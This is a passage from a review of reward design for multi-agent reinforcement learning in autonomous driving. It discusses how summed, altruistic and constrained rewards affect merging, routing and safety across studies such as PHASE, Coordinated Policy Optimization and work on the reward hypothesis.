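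In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much the timing of a warning matters. They added hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to recorded traffic, then varied when each one came into view while keeping the time and place of the potential collision fixed. With longer warnings, one driving program's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5%. A second program, which had learned to drive from data, showed the opposite trend, so earlier information helps only if the policy uses it well.

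Ma and colleagues also identified encounters in which they could find a safe manoeuvre only if the vehicle had seen the hazard sooner. In these cases, a reward has to encourage slowing down before the hazard is visible. When they trained the second program on examples of safe manoeuvres, its collision rate fell by 54.8 percentage points in encounters where a collision was avoidable after the hazard appeared. But the added caution also meant that it travelled 12.7 metres less, on average, when they removed the hazard.

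### Different destinations and driving styles

A reward for fast progress may suit a car staying on the motorway but not one leaving at the next exit. The exiting car gets more reward by staying in the fast lane, so it may cut across traffic at the last moment. One solution is to use a different reward formula for each goal. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) has separate rewards for passengers who ask for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or an emergency stop.

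This works only for vehicles whose goals the designer knows. Other drivers' intentions are private, so *iPLAN* (Wu, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) trains agents to infer them from recent movements. Each agent estimates its neighbours' general driving styles and their immediate responses to traffic. On a simulated highway with a mix of aggressive and conservative vehicles, these agents had a 25.3% higher success rate and survived 13.7% longer than agents trained with IPPO, a standard method in which each agent learns separately.

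### A total can hide serious harm to one agent

Differences between agents create another problem when the designer adds their rewards together. According to Hu and colleagues, the standard objective in MARL is to maximise the sum of all agents' rewards. Suppose 30 cars are on the through lane and one loaded truck is waiting on the ramp. If the cars close up, each saves 2 seconds, but the truck, which needs a longer gap than a car, waits an extra 50 seconds. The fleet saves 10 seconds in total, so closing up gives the higher total reward. With 60 cars, it would still do so even if the truck waited almost two minutes longer.

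A summed reward allows more harm as more agents benefit. Averaging doesn't help, because dividing every total by the same number of vehicles leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Small gains for many cars can outweigh even a crash. Suppose a vehicle that crashes loses 200 points, the collision weight that Chen and colleagues used in their merging study. If following more closely earns each of 50 cars an extra 5 points over an episode, together they gain 250 points. The total reward would then be higher under this policy even if it made the truck crash in every episode.

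Wang and Lawry show that when a team's reward is a weighted sum of individual rewards, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its values to the individual agents. Two policies with the same total therefore count as equally good, whether the agents share the losses or one agent bears them all. A designer could give the truck more weight, but would have to know in advance which vehicle was at risk. Social value orientation, which gives each driver a stake in other drivers' rewards, still adds gains and losses together.

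Another option is to judge each policy by its result for the worst-off vehicle. The truck's 50-second wait would then count against closing up, however many cars benefited. But a minimum ignores improvements for everyone else, and in a large fleet most agents would usually have no effect on it, so it is hard to learn from. Replacing a sum with a minimum can also change how agents should divide their work, even if their bodies, information and goals are identical.

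### When identical agents should behave differently

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, studied which team rewards favour specialists over agents that all behave alike. In their model, N agents divide their effort among M tasks. Agent i puts effort rᵢⱼ into task j, and its efforts add up to at most 1. An inner aggregator T combines the agents' efforts on each task into a task score. An outer aggregator U then combines the task scores into the team reward:

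R = U(T₁(a₁), T₂(a₂), …, T_M(a_M))

Here aⱼ lists every agent's effort on task j. Both aggregators treat their inputs symmetrically, and neither gives a lower score when an input rises. The heterogeneity gain is

ΔR = R_het − R_hom

where R_het is the highest reward available when agents may divide their effort differently, and R_hom is the highest available when they must all divide it in the same way.

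When a team has two agents and two tasks and the outer aggregator is the minimum, the team's score is its score on the worse task. Specialists each put all their effort into one task, while identical agents each split their effort equally between the two.

| Inner aggregator | Specialists | Identical agents | Heterogeneity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max (the greatest effort counts) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
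| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Min (the least effort counts) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With max, each task needs only one committed agent, so the specialists complete both. With mean, each task gets half of the available effort whether or not the agents specialise. With min, specialising is harmful, but the gain from letting agents differ is zero rather than negative because they can still choose to act alike.

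If agents cannot split their effort, identical agents must all choose the same task, and the other task gets a score of 0. The heterogeneity gain then rises to 1 with an inner max and to 0.5 with an inner mean.

The general result depends on whether an aggregator favours uneven or even effort. When some of the effort on a task moves from an agent doing less to an agent doing more, and the total stays the same, a Schur-convex aggregator never gives a lower score and a Schur-concave one never gives a higher score. Max is Schur-convex and min is Schur-concave. A mean or a sum is both, because it depends only on the total.

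Amir and colleagues prove three theorems for effort that agents can split freely, with at least two agents and two tasks:

- **Theorem 3.1.** If every inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex and the outer aggregator rises whenever any task score rises, then ΔR is positive. The exception is when every best plan for identical agents puts everyone on a single task. The proof starts with the best identical plan and concentrates the effort on each task in fewer agents, which raises the task scores.
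- **Theorem 3.2.** If every inner aggregator is Schur-concave, ΔR is zero. Any plan can be evened out without lowering a task score.
- **Theorem 3.3.** Suppose the task scores are never negative, are zero when nobody works on the task, and always add up to the same total. If the outer aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, ΔR is zero. The best plan is to put everything into one task, which identical agents can do.

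An outer minimum does not meet the condition in Theorem 3.1, because raising the better task's score leaves the minimum unchanged. Amir and colleagues therefore worked out the cases with min, mean and max separately. Theorem 3.2 covers the common reward that adds up effort across agents and tasks, and implies that specialising brings no advantage under that reward.

They then tested the predictions by training teams in which each agent had its own neural network and teams in which all agents shared one. The table gives the difference in reward between the two kinds of team, averaged over several training runs. The scales differ between rows.

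| Experiment | Inner max, outer min | Inner max, outer mean | Inner mean, outer mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, divisible effort | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Matrix game, all-or-nothing effort | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multi-goal capture | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Tag | 3.47 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Football | 1.76 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The matrix games were one-step versions of the model with four agents and four tasks. With divisible effort, the theory predicts 0.75 for both of the first two columns, and the trained agents came close to that value. In multi-goal capture, agents moved towards goals, and their effort on each goal depended on how near they were to it. With an inner max and outer min, agents sharing a network headed for the midpoint between two goals, while agents with separate networks each went to a different goal.

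In tag, two chasers pursued two escapees. The result of 0.36 is weak evidence of a gain because it varied so much between runs (standard deviation 1.44). In football, one agent needed to go for the ball while the other blocked an opponent. The aggregators supplied only part of the football reward but still predicted which versions favoured specialists.

Separate networks took longer than a shared network to learn the best plan when it was for every agent to do the same thing. In a matrix game with eight agents and eight tasks, they were 0.75 behind the shared network under one reward of this kind.

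The advantage of separate networks also depended on what the agents could observe. Amir and colleagues gave the agents in multi-goal capture a sensor for detecting one another and gradually increased its range. The advantage shrank and eventually disappeared, because agents sharing a network could now see each other and choose different goals, as the task required.

The theory assumes that all agents are equally capable, so it does not cover a fleet of cars and trucks. Amir and colleagues note that different behaviour is often trivially necessary when agents' abilities differ, and they leave open how the physics of an environment affects the gain. They also measured only performance, so any conclusion about safety is an inference.

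A plausible inference is that cars may need to specialise when two trucks are trying to merge and each needs a through-lane car to brake firmly. If two cars each brake weakly for both trucks, neither gap may be long enough. Each truck needs only one car to brake firmly, but both trucks must get in, which corresponds to taking the max over cars for each truck and then the min over trucks. A reward that added up the cars' braking would not distinguish two safe gaps from several inadequate ones. The danger would be greatest for cars that share a policy and cannot see each other. Specialising could create a different risk, because a car that always does the braking is more exposed to being hit from behind, and a score based only on the trucks would not count that risk.

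### Cars and trucks under one policy

*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) describes PHASE, a motorway traffic simulator that handles several of these differences at once. It is trained through self-play, in which one policy controls every vehicle and learns by driving among copies of itself. Each vehicle has its own destination, target speed (up to 40 metres per second), dimensions, type (car or articulated truck), and limits on acceleration and braking. The policy receives all of this as input, so it can drive a truck differently from a car without a separate network.

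The reward is still one formula with the same weights for every vehicle, but several terms adapt to the individual:

- The speed penalty depends on the difference from the vehicle's own target.
- The progress reward divides by current speed, so fast vehicles don't earn more simply by covering more ground.
- The penalty for pointing in the wrong direction grows during the last five seconds before the destination, which encourages vehicles to change lane in good time.

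There is no bonus for a particular headway, so trucks have no direct incentive to follow as closely as cars.

PHASE gives the collision penalty only to the vehicle at fault, which it defines as the vehicle behind, or both vehicles if neither is clearly behind the other. This avoids punishing a careful driver who is hit from the rear, and Qiu and colleagues found that the rule made training more stable. But a car could cut in just ahead of a truck and brake, and the truck would be penalized for failing to stop. The rule could therefore encourage cars to shift danger onto the vehicles least able to avoid it, although Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

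Qiu and colleagues also corrected for a version of the summing problem in the training data. Late in training, their most crowded scenes contained an average of 200 vehicles and their sparsest 32. If every vehicle counted equally, slow, dense traffic would dominate what the policy learned, so they divided each scene's contribution by its number of vehicles. This gave sparse, fast traffic an influence similar to that of dense traffic.

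PHASE was tested on 512 ten-second scenes from exiD, a set of German motorway traffic recordings not used in training. Success meant reaching the destination without causing a collision with another vehicle.

| System | Collisions with vehicles | Collisions with road edge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHASE | 0.7% | 1.2% | 96.3% |
| PHASE without scene correction | 3.7% | 1.1% | 87.3% |
| PHASE without gradual changes to rewards and scenes | 2.3% | 7.8% | 83.9% |
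| Earlier self-play system | 19.5% | 24.7% | 26.6% |

The scene correction made a clear difference, but Qiu and colleagues did not report separate tests of the fault rule or the speed-adjusted progress reward. The earlier system also differed from PHASE in many ways, so we cannot attribute the large gap between them to the reward alone.

A collision rate of 0.7% is low for simulated traffic of this kind, but it would be very high on a real road. If it is the share of vehicles that collide in a ten-second scene, it amounts to about one collision for every 24 minutes of driving. The scenes were unusually demanding, since each included at least one lane change, and PHASE is meant to provide traffic for testing automated vehicles, not to drive real ones. The results also combine cars and trucks, so the rate for trucks could be much higher than the overall rate.

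## What happens when each agent maximises its own reward?

PHASE rewards each vehicle only for its own trip, so a vehicle gets no reward when another arrives safely. Traffic can still go well if the actions that increase one vehicle's reward also help the others. If they don't, the agents may face a social dilemma, in which each agent benefits from acting selfishly but all are worse off when everyone does.

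### Greed, fear and learned behaviour

In the simplest social dilemmas, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, and if both defect, each receives P. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use four conditions to define a dilemma:

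- R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S, so cooperating with a cooperator is better than cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation is better than taking turns to exploit each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), so there is some reason to defect.

Three well-known games meet these conditions for different reasons.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Reason to defect |
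|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Greed |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Fear |

Two cars trying to enter the same gap are in a situation that resembles the game of chicken. Each does best by going first while the other yields, but if neither yields, both get their worst outcome.

Real drivers can brake a little or a lot, early or late, rather than making a single choice between cooperating and defecting. They have to learn how to help or obstruct as well as whether to do so. Leibo and colleagues therefore extended the definition of a social dilemma to stochastic games. They pick a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and use it to sort trained policies into cooperators and defectors. They then run these policies against each other for whole episodes and enter the average returns as R, P, S and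 T. If the four numbers meet the conditions, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Agents can also fire a beam at their rival, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while but earn no points. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. The reward formula was the same in every setting and had no term for attacking, so nobody could have predicted from it alone how aggressive the agents would become.

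The agents' abilities also mattered. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by catching prey together. The researchers argue that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A more capable learner may therefore cooperate more or less under the same reward, depending on which behaviour takes more skill. Opening a gap for a merging car probably takes more skill than closing one, which would make merging more like Wolfpack.

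Researchers still use games of this kind. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide a faster set in *SocialJax* and check that each game is a dilemma. The same problem can arise when agents work for different people who share a resource.

### Two roads and a missing charge

A classic example from the economist Arthur Pigou shows how drivers can waste time even when each makes the best choice for themselves. Two roads connect two towns. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it.

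The second road never takes longer than the first, so drivers who care only about their own time all choose it. Then x is 1 and everyone travels for an hour. If the drivers split between the roads instead, the average time is

x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1

The average travel time is lowest at x = ½, where it is 0.75 hours. Half the drivers take 30 minutes, the other half take an hour, and nobody is slower than before. But this split is not an equilibrium, because any driver on the slow road could save almost 30 minutes by switching.

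Each driver ignores the delay they cause others. On the second road, travel time rises by one hour per unit of x, and a fraction x of all drivers experience the increase, so one more driver delays the others by x × 1 = x hours in total. If drivers have to add this delay to their own travel time of x hours, the second road counts as 2x hours. It is then the better choice only while x is below ½, so selfish choices produce the best split.

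For human drivers, the charge would be a toll. At the best split, it would be worth half an hour, which cancels the fast road's advantage, so drivers would benefit only if they got the toll money back in some form. For learning vehicles, the designer can subtract the delay each vehicle causes others from its reward, which gives a difference reward with staying off the road as the default. The passengers pay nothing, but half of them still travel for twice as long as the others, and the formula doesn't determine which half.

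### Vehicles that learn their own routes

Pigou's drivers reach a bad equilibrium, but vehicles that learn by trial and error may not reach any equilibrium. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with 22 drivers who commute every day by one of two routes. Where the routes meet, traffic on the shorter one has to give way to traffic on the longer one.

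The simulated human drivers learned for 200 days and settled on the shorter route, with an average trip of 53.1 seconds. Ten of them then became automated vehicles. Each automated vehicle received its departure time and the number of earlier vehicles that had taken each route, and its reward was the negative of its own travel time. The other 12 drivers kept to their usual route.

All the algorithms tested found the best route quickly when only one vehicle was learning, but when ten learned at once for thousands of simulated days, only two of seven algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, settled on it. The table gives average travel times in seconds after training.

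| Algorithm | The 12 human drivers | All 22 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| IPPO | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| QMIX | 66.2 | 67.0 |
| VDN | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| IQL | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| MASAC | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| ISAC | 71.5 | 71.8 |

The 53.1-second average before the change covers all 22 drivers, so the last column gives the fairer comparison. With ISAC, the average trip became 35% longer. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as three to five learning vehicles. Even the two algorithms that succeeded needed more than 1,000 simulated days, or years of commuting.

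In this network, unlike in Pigou's example, everyone taking the shorter route is both an equilibrium and the fastest arrangement for the group, so selfish incentives don't explain the failure. The vehicles had a suitable reward but didn't learn from it. Psarou and colleagues suggest that QMIX and VDN may have performed poorly because they are designed for cooperative teams.

IPPO and MAPPO, the algorithms that had succeeded, did worse when the simulated human drivers could also switch routes, with a 10% chance of doing so. Both algorithms still settled, but traffic moved towards the network's second, slower equilibrium, in which everyone takes the longer route. The human drivers' average trip rose to 74.1 seconds with IPPO and 78.0 with MAPPO, longer than with any of the algorithms that had failed to settle in the earlier test.

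Real commuters would suffer these delays only if the vehicles learned on public roads. Psarou and colleagues argue that they might have to, because current simulators reproduce human route choice too poorly. This is the weakest step in the argument, since a fleet operator could use conventional route planning or limit how many vehicles experiment at once. The experiment does show that testing one learning vehicle reveals little about how ten will behave.

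### Adding other people's delay to the reward

A follow-up study applied Pigou's remedy. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, gave each vehicle a reward with two parts:

reward = α·(minus own travel time) − β·(delay caused to others)

To calculate the second part, they reran each day's traffic without the vehicle and compared everyone else's travel times. One version counted delays only to other automated vehicles, and the other counted delays to all drivers.

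On the same two-route network, with β set to 200, the vehicles came close to the best arrangement after about 100 days of training. Human drivers averaged 51 to 52 seconds with either version of the new reward, compared with 64 to 70 seconds, depending on the algorithm, with selfish rewards and the same short training. The automated vehicles also improved, from 62–66 seconds to 57–59. Counting human drivers' delays in the reward made little difference, since the best route for the automated vehicles was also the best for everyone.

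The researchers then tried a road network based on the real town of Saint-Arnoult, where the selfish equilibrium and the best arrangement differ. Ten of the 111 travellers used automated vehicles, each with three possible routes, and trained for 300 days with β at 0.3. Total travel time fell from 27,494 seconds with selfish rewards to 27,489 when the reward counted everyone's delay, a saving of 0.02%. The selfish result varied by more than that between runs. Six of the ten automated vehicles had shorter trips and four had longer ones. One vehicle saved 7 seconds, about as much as all ten saved in total. A large effect was unlikely with so few automated vehicles and so little training, but the result gives almost no evidence that the method works beyond the toy network.

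Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues also argue that the extra term leaves the equilibria unchanged. They checked all 1,024 combinations of routes in the toy network and found the same single equilibrium for values of β up to 100. But they assume in their proof that any vehicle that shortens its own trip by switching routes also helps the others. In Pigou's example, drivers who move to the faster road slow the others down. On roads like his, the charge is useful because it changes the equilibrium.

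The number of simulations required limits the method in practice. Each combination of routes needs one extra simulation per automated vehicle, so the toy network alone could require 10,240 extra runs.

The second affects fairness. Before adding up the delays, the researchers pass each one through tanh, a function that squeezes it to between −1 and 1, so a delay of 3 seconds counts almost as much as one of 30. In the earlier example of 30 cars closing up while a truck waits on the ramp, the truck's extra 50 seconds would count as 1. Each car's saving of 2 seconds would count as 0.96, or about 29 for all the cars. A plain sum already favoured closing up, and this formula would favour it far more strongly.

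### Giving each agent a stake in the others

Marginal-cost rewards need a rerun of the traffic to find out who delayed whom. A simpler approach gives each agent a share of the other agents' rewards. Social psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own, and they express it as an angle φ. For agent i, the combined reward is

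Rᵢ = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (others' reward)

At φ = 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it weighs its own reward and other agents' rewards equally, and at 90° it ignores its own reward. A negative angle would make it gain from other agents' losses.

Suppose a through-lane car loses 2 points by slowing down, and the ramp car gains 10. The through-lane car's combined reward changes by −2 cos φ + 10 sin φ, which is positive when φ is above about 11°, so even a small weight on the ramp car's reward makes yielding worthwhile.

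Toghi, Valiente and colleagues tested this idea in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), using a simulated merge with four automated cars and models of human drivers. They designed the scene so that the ramp car could merge safely only if all the automated cars helped. When a human-driven car tried to merge and the automated cars were selfish, most attempts failed. The next table compares two versions with altruistic cars.

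| Altruistic cars | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

In one example, an automated car learned to slow down and change lanes to make room for a car merging from a ramp, then moved back once that car had merged. In total, the cars travelled further than when each maximised its own reward, even though some had to brake.

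Cars in this simulator could not stop on the ramp, so a car that failed to merge hit the barrier at the end. Most of the crashes are therefore failed merges counted again, which is why the percentages for crashes and failed merges are almost the same. A real driver could often stop and wait, which would turn many of these crashes into delays.

The reward design also made the result more likely. The bonus for a successful merge had about ten times the influence of the other terms, and it belonged to the altruistic part of the formula, so selfish cars received nothing for letting the ramp car in. The experiment shows that cars can learn a difficult joint manoeuvre when they are rewarded for it, but it is weaker evidence that altruism makes driving safer in general.

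Some of the same researchers soon supplemented altruistic rewards with a separate program that blocks high-risk actions (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022, *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*). They pointed out that cooperative manoeuvres can earn high rewards but lead to crashes if the other driver doesn't cooperate. They also concluded that social coordination matters more when human drivers are aggressive.

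### Learning how much to care

Choosing φ by hand means training many sets of agents and comparing the results. In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) automated this search with a two-level method, Coordinated Policy Optimization. Each vehicle learns to maximise a mixture of its own reward and the average reward of vehicles within a fixed radius. At the same time, the algorithm adjusts the distribution from which it draws φ to raise the average reward of all vehicles.

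They tested it in five simulated traffic scenes that began with 10 to 40 vehicles, repeating each experiment eight times. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations.

| Scene | Own reward only | Neighbours' average only | Learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
| Intersection | 60.5 | 66.8 | 79.0 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 | 57.3 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 71.6 | 79.7 |
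| Parking lot | 61.1 | 6.3 | 65.0 |

Training vehicles on a learned mixture of their own and their neighbours' rewards helped most at the intersection, which had no traffic lights. Vehicles trained only on their own rewards drove straight into the middle and blocked one another, while those trained on the mixture yielded and queued. Too much altruism caused problems in the parking lot, where vehicles trained only on their neighbours' average reward rarely reached their own destinations.

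Peng and colleagues also trained each vehicle on the average reward of all vehicles in the scene. No vehicle reached its destination in any of the five scenes. The researchers attribute this to credit assignment, because such a broad average does not isolate the effect of a vehicle's own actions.

The learned mixture also did best on safety in all five scenes, but the researchers scaled the plot of total crashes separately for each scene, so it doesn't show crash rates. Between 14% and 35% of vehicles still failed to arrive, which would be unacceptable on a real road. The method was meant for simulating traffic, and newer simulators have gone much further, including PHASE, which based rewards on each vehicle's own trip. Its motorway scenes are too different for a direct comparison, but its success suggests that a vehicle's reward doesn't always need to explicitly include other drivers' rewards.

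### Who decides φ, and who counts as "others"?

Social value orientation expresses a value judgement as an angle, which someone still has to choose. Toghi and colleagues chose the angle that minimised the average of two percentages, the share of merges that failed and the share of episodes with a crash. This average treats a failed merge as being as bad as a crash. In their simulator the two nearly always happened together, so the equal weighting hardly mattered. On a road where drivers can stop and wait, it could favour an angle that prevents many delays but leads to a few crashes.

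Coordinated Policy Optimization removes the need to pick φ by hand, but the designer still has to choose the objective used to set it. The algorithm maximises the average reward of all vehicles, which can be high even when one of them is seriously harmed.

The same angle can also produce different behaviour in different formulas. In the yielding example, the through-lane car yields once φ exceeds about 11°. If "others' reward" is instead an average over five neighbours, and only the ramp car gains, the average gain is 2 points instead of 10, and the through-lane car yields only if φ is above 45°. Toghi and colleagues sum other vehicles' rewards, while Peng and colleagues average them, so a φ that works well in one system can't simply be copied to another.

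Which agents count as "others" can matter even more. Toghi and colleagues separated concern for automated cars from concern for human drivers. When automated cars cared only about one another, a human-driven car still failed to merge from the ramp in most episodes, much as it did when they were selfish.

A company could easily build such a fleet unintentionally, because it has accurate data on its own vehicles but only estimates for everyone else's. A reward limited to a neighbourhood radius leaves out drivers further back. Pedestrians and cyclists count only if the designer includes a reward for them, and none of these merging or routing formulas includes one.

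### Cooperation from simple individual rewards

Some researchers have found that agents can cooperate even when their rewards don't explicitly include other agents' rewards. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) trained automated cars on a simulated one-kilometre, three-lane ring road shared with human-driver models. Each car's reward was its own speed minus a penalty for changing lane. They tested four traffic densities, with automated cars making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic.

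*Emergence of Collective Rationality in Mixed Autonomous Driving Systems*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reports that automated cars gradually grouped together and left more room for human drivers in other lanes. Maximum traffic flow was 90 to 130 vehicles per hour per lane higher than with SUMO's standard lane-changing rule. The researchers estimate that human drivers received about 65% of the benefit. They call the effect collective rationality, meaning that a group cooperates even though each member pursues its own interest, and report that simple rewards produced it consistently across a range of scenarios.

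Several features of the ring-road experiment made cooperation easier:

- The cars learned only when to change lane. A fixed rule controlled their speed and distance from the car ahead, so they could not learn to tailgate or block a gap by accelerating.
- The researchers assumed that an automated car would follow another automated car at 1 second, but a human-driven car at 1.25 seconds. Grouping together therefore saved road space by design.
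- All the automated cars shared one neural network, as if they belonged to the same company.
- The tests left out fully congested traffic, where the researchers' theory predicts that this kind of cooperation is less likely.

The reward was not purely selfish either. Chen, Li and Zhang included the lane-change penalty partly because lane changes disturb surrounding traffic. They counted a result as a success if neither group was more than 4% slower than under the standard rule, so not everyone gained in every setting. They measured speed and flow, so the study doesn't show whether this kind of cooperation prevents crashes.

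In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) let cars control their speed and, in some tests, their path. A car received +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky driving and being far from its destination. The reward had no terms for lanes, traffic lights or giving way.

The cars nevertheless learned to keep to one side of the road, stop at signals and form fast lanes. At an intersection copied from a real one, they yielded to whichever car arrived first about 85% of the time. They kept a safe distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in recorded traffic.

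These habits depended on crowded roads and poor visibility. The researchers simulated faulty sensors by randomly deleting some of what each car detected. Cars with imperfect sensors relied more on lanes and signals, because they could not be sure of spotting one another in time. With a clear view or few other cars, they broke the rules more often. But with 75% of the sensor readings missing, the cars learned poorly.

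The training method also encouraged cooperation. The researchers trained one policy to control every car and maximise the sum of all the cars' returns, so a policy that learned to cut in would also control the cars it cut off. Both cars in a collision lost a point, whoever caused it, which gave each an incentive to avoid the other's mistakes. Fleets from competing companies, each trained for its own customers, would not have these incentives.

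The safety results are less reassuring than they look, because the failure rate of 1.55% is about three and a half times the human rate of 0.44%. The definition of a safe distance also assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, a weakness it shares with a penalty based on time to collision.

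## Can a single number express a safety requirement?

Most of the rewards described so far are weighted sums of progress, collisions and other drivers' delays, but people often state safety requirements as limits. A road authority might want as many cars as possible to get through a junction, provided that conflicts (near misses in which someone has to brake hard or swerve) stay below a certain rate. To train cars on a scalar reward, the designer has to translate that limit into a weight, and sometimes no weight produces the result the authority wants.

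### A limit that no weight selects

Suppose a fleet can drive through the junction in two ways. If it drives cautiously, 4 cars get through each minute and there are no conflicts. If it drives boldly, 10 cars get through each minute, with an average of 0.1 conflicts a minute. The authority's limit is an average of 0.04 conflicts a minute.

Always driving boldly breaks the limit, and always driving cautiously passes fewer cars than the limit allows, so the best policy mixes the two. If each minute the fleet has a 60% chance of driving cautiously and a 40% chance of driving boldly, on average it causes 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 conflicts a minute and passes 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 cars.

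Now suppose the reward is 1 point per car minus w points per conflict. A fleet that drives boldly for a fraction p of the time has an expected score of

4(1 − p) + (10 − 0.1w)p = 4 + (6 − 0.1w)p

If w is below 60, the score rises with p, so the best policy is to drive boldly all the time. If w is above 60, the best policy is to drive cautiously all the time. At exactly 60, every mixture scores 4, including constant bold driving, so the reward doesn't favour 40% over any other mixture. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the general reason: sometimes only a randomised policy is optimal under a limit, whereas every scalar reward has an optimal policy that involves no randomness.

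A third driving style might help. Suppose a steady style causes exactly 0.04 conflicts a minute. If it passes 7 cars, it scores highest for any weight between 50 and 75, and the designer can find such a weight by trial and error. If it passes only 6 cars, it beats cautious driving only when w is below 50 and bold driving only when w is above about 67, so it never scores highest at any weight. That matters if the authority rules out random mixing and wants one consistent style. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that weighted sums miss any option that lies in a dip in the curve of best available trade-offs.

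The authority may have good reason to rule out mixing. People who reach the junction during a bold minute face two and a half times the permitted conflict rate, even though the average is within the limit.

### The assumptions behind the reward hypothesis

According to the reward hypothesis, maximising the expected total of a single number can capture any goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are records of everything an agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can capture these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

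- Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
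- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, which may depend on that step but not on what follows.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee that the designer can assign each complete history a number, called its utility. The fifth axiom lets the designer divide that utility into step-by-step rewards. Without it, the designer could still reward each step by the resulting change in utility, but calculating that change might require remembering the whole trip.

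Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that rewards have meaning only through the preferences they produce. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and multiplying every reward by ten leaves the preferences unchanged. The theorem also depends on how preferences between histories become preferences between policies. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is better than another if its histories are always preferable from some time onwards. Abel and Ho consider this a natural choice but expect researchers to find others.

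Limits on averages can break both independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract two-step decision, but the junction works just as well. The authority prefers cautious driving to bold driving because bold driving breaks the limit. If each is instead mixed with cautious driving, 40% to 60%, the cautious mix still passes 4 cars, while the bold mix passes 6.4 and stays within the limit. The authority now prefers the bold mix, and this reversal violates independence.

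The authority prefers the 40% mixture to cautious driving, and cautious driving to bold driving. These preferences violate continuity, which requires some gamble between the mixture and bold driving to be exactly as good as cautious driving. The mixture is already at the limit, so adding any chance of bold driving exceeds the limit and makes the gamble worse than cautious driving. Adding none leaves the mixture itself, which is better than cautious driving.

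Risk-averse goals can break the fifth axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the goal penalizes variation in the total heavily enough, the best choice is the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. An agent that observes only its present situation cannot do this. Adding the first reward to what the agent observes solves the problem.

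The extra memory makes it possible to reward this hedging, but it does not reproduce everything about a variance penalty, which can also violate independence. Suppose the penalty is 3 times the variance. A guaranteed total of 1 is better than a guaranteed total of 0, so independence requires an even chance of either to be at least as good as a guaranteed 0. But the even chance scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, which is worse.

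Memory also helps when a limit applies to each trip separately. For example, if the car counts how many times it brakes hard during a trip, the designer can deduct points whenever the count passes three. But a limit on the average across many trips can still violate independence, however much data the car stores.

### Which goals reduce to a weighted sum?

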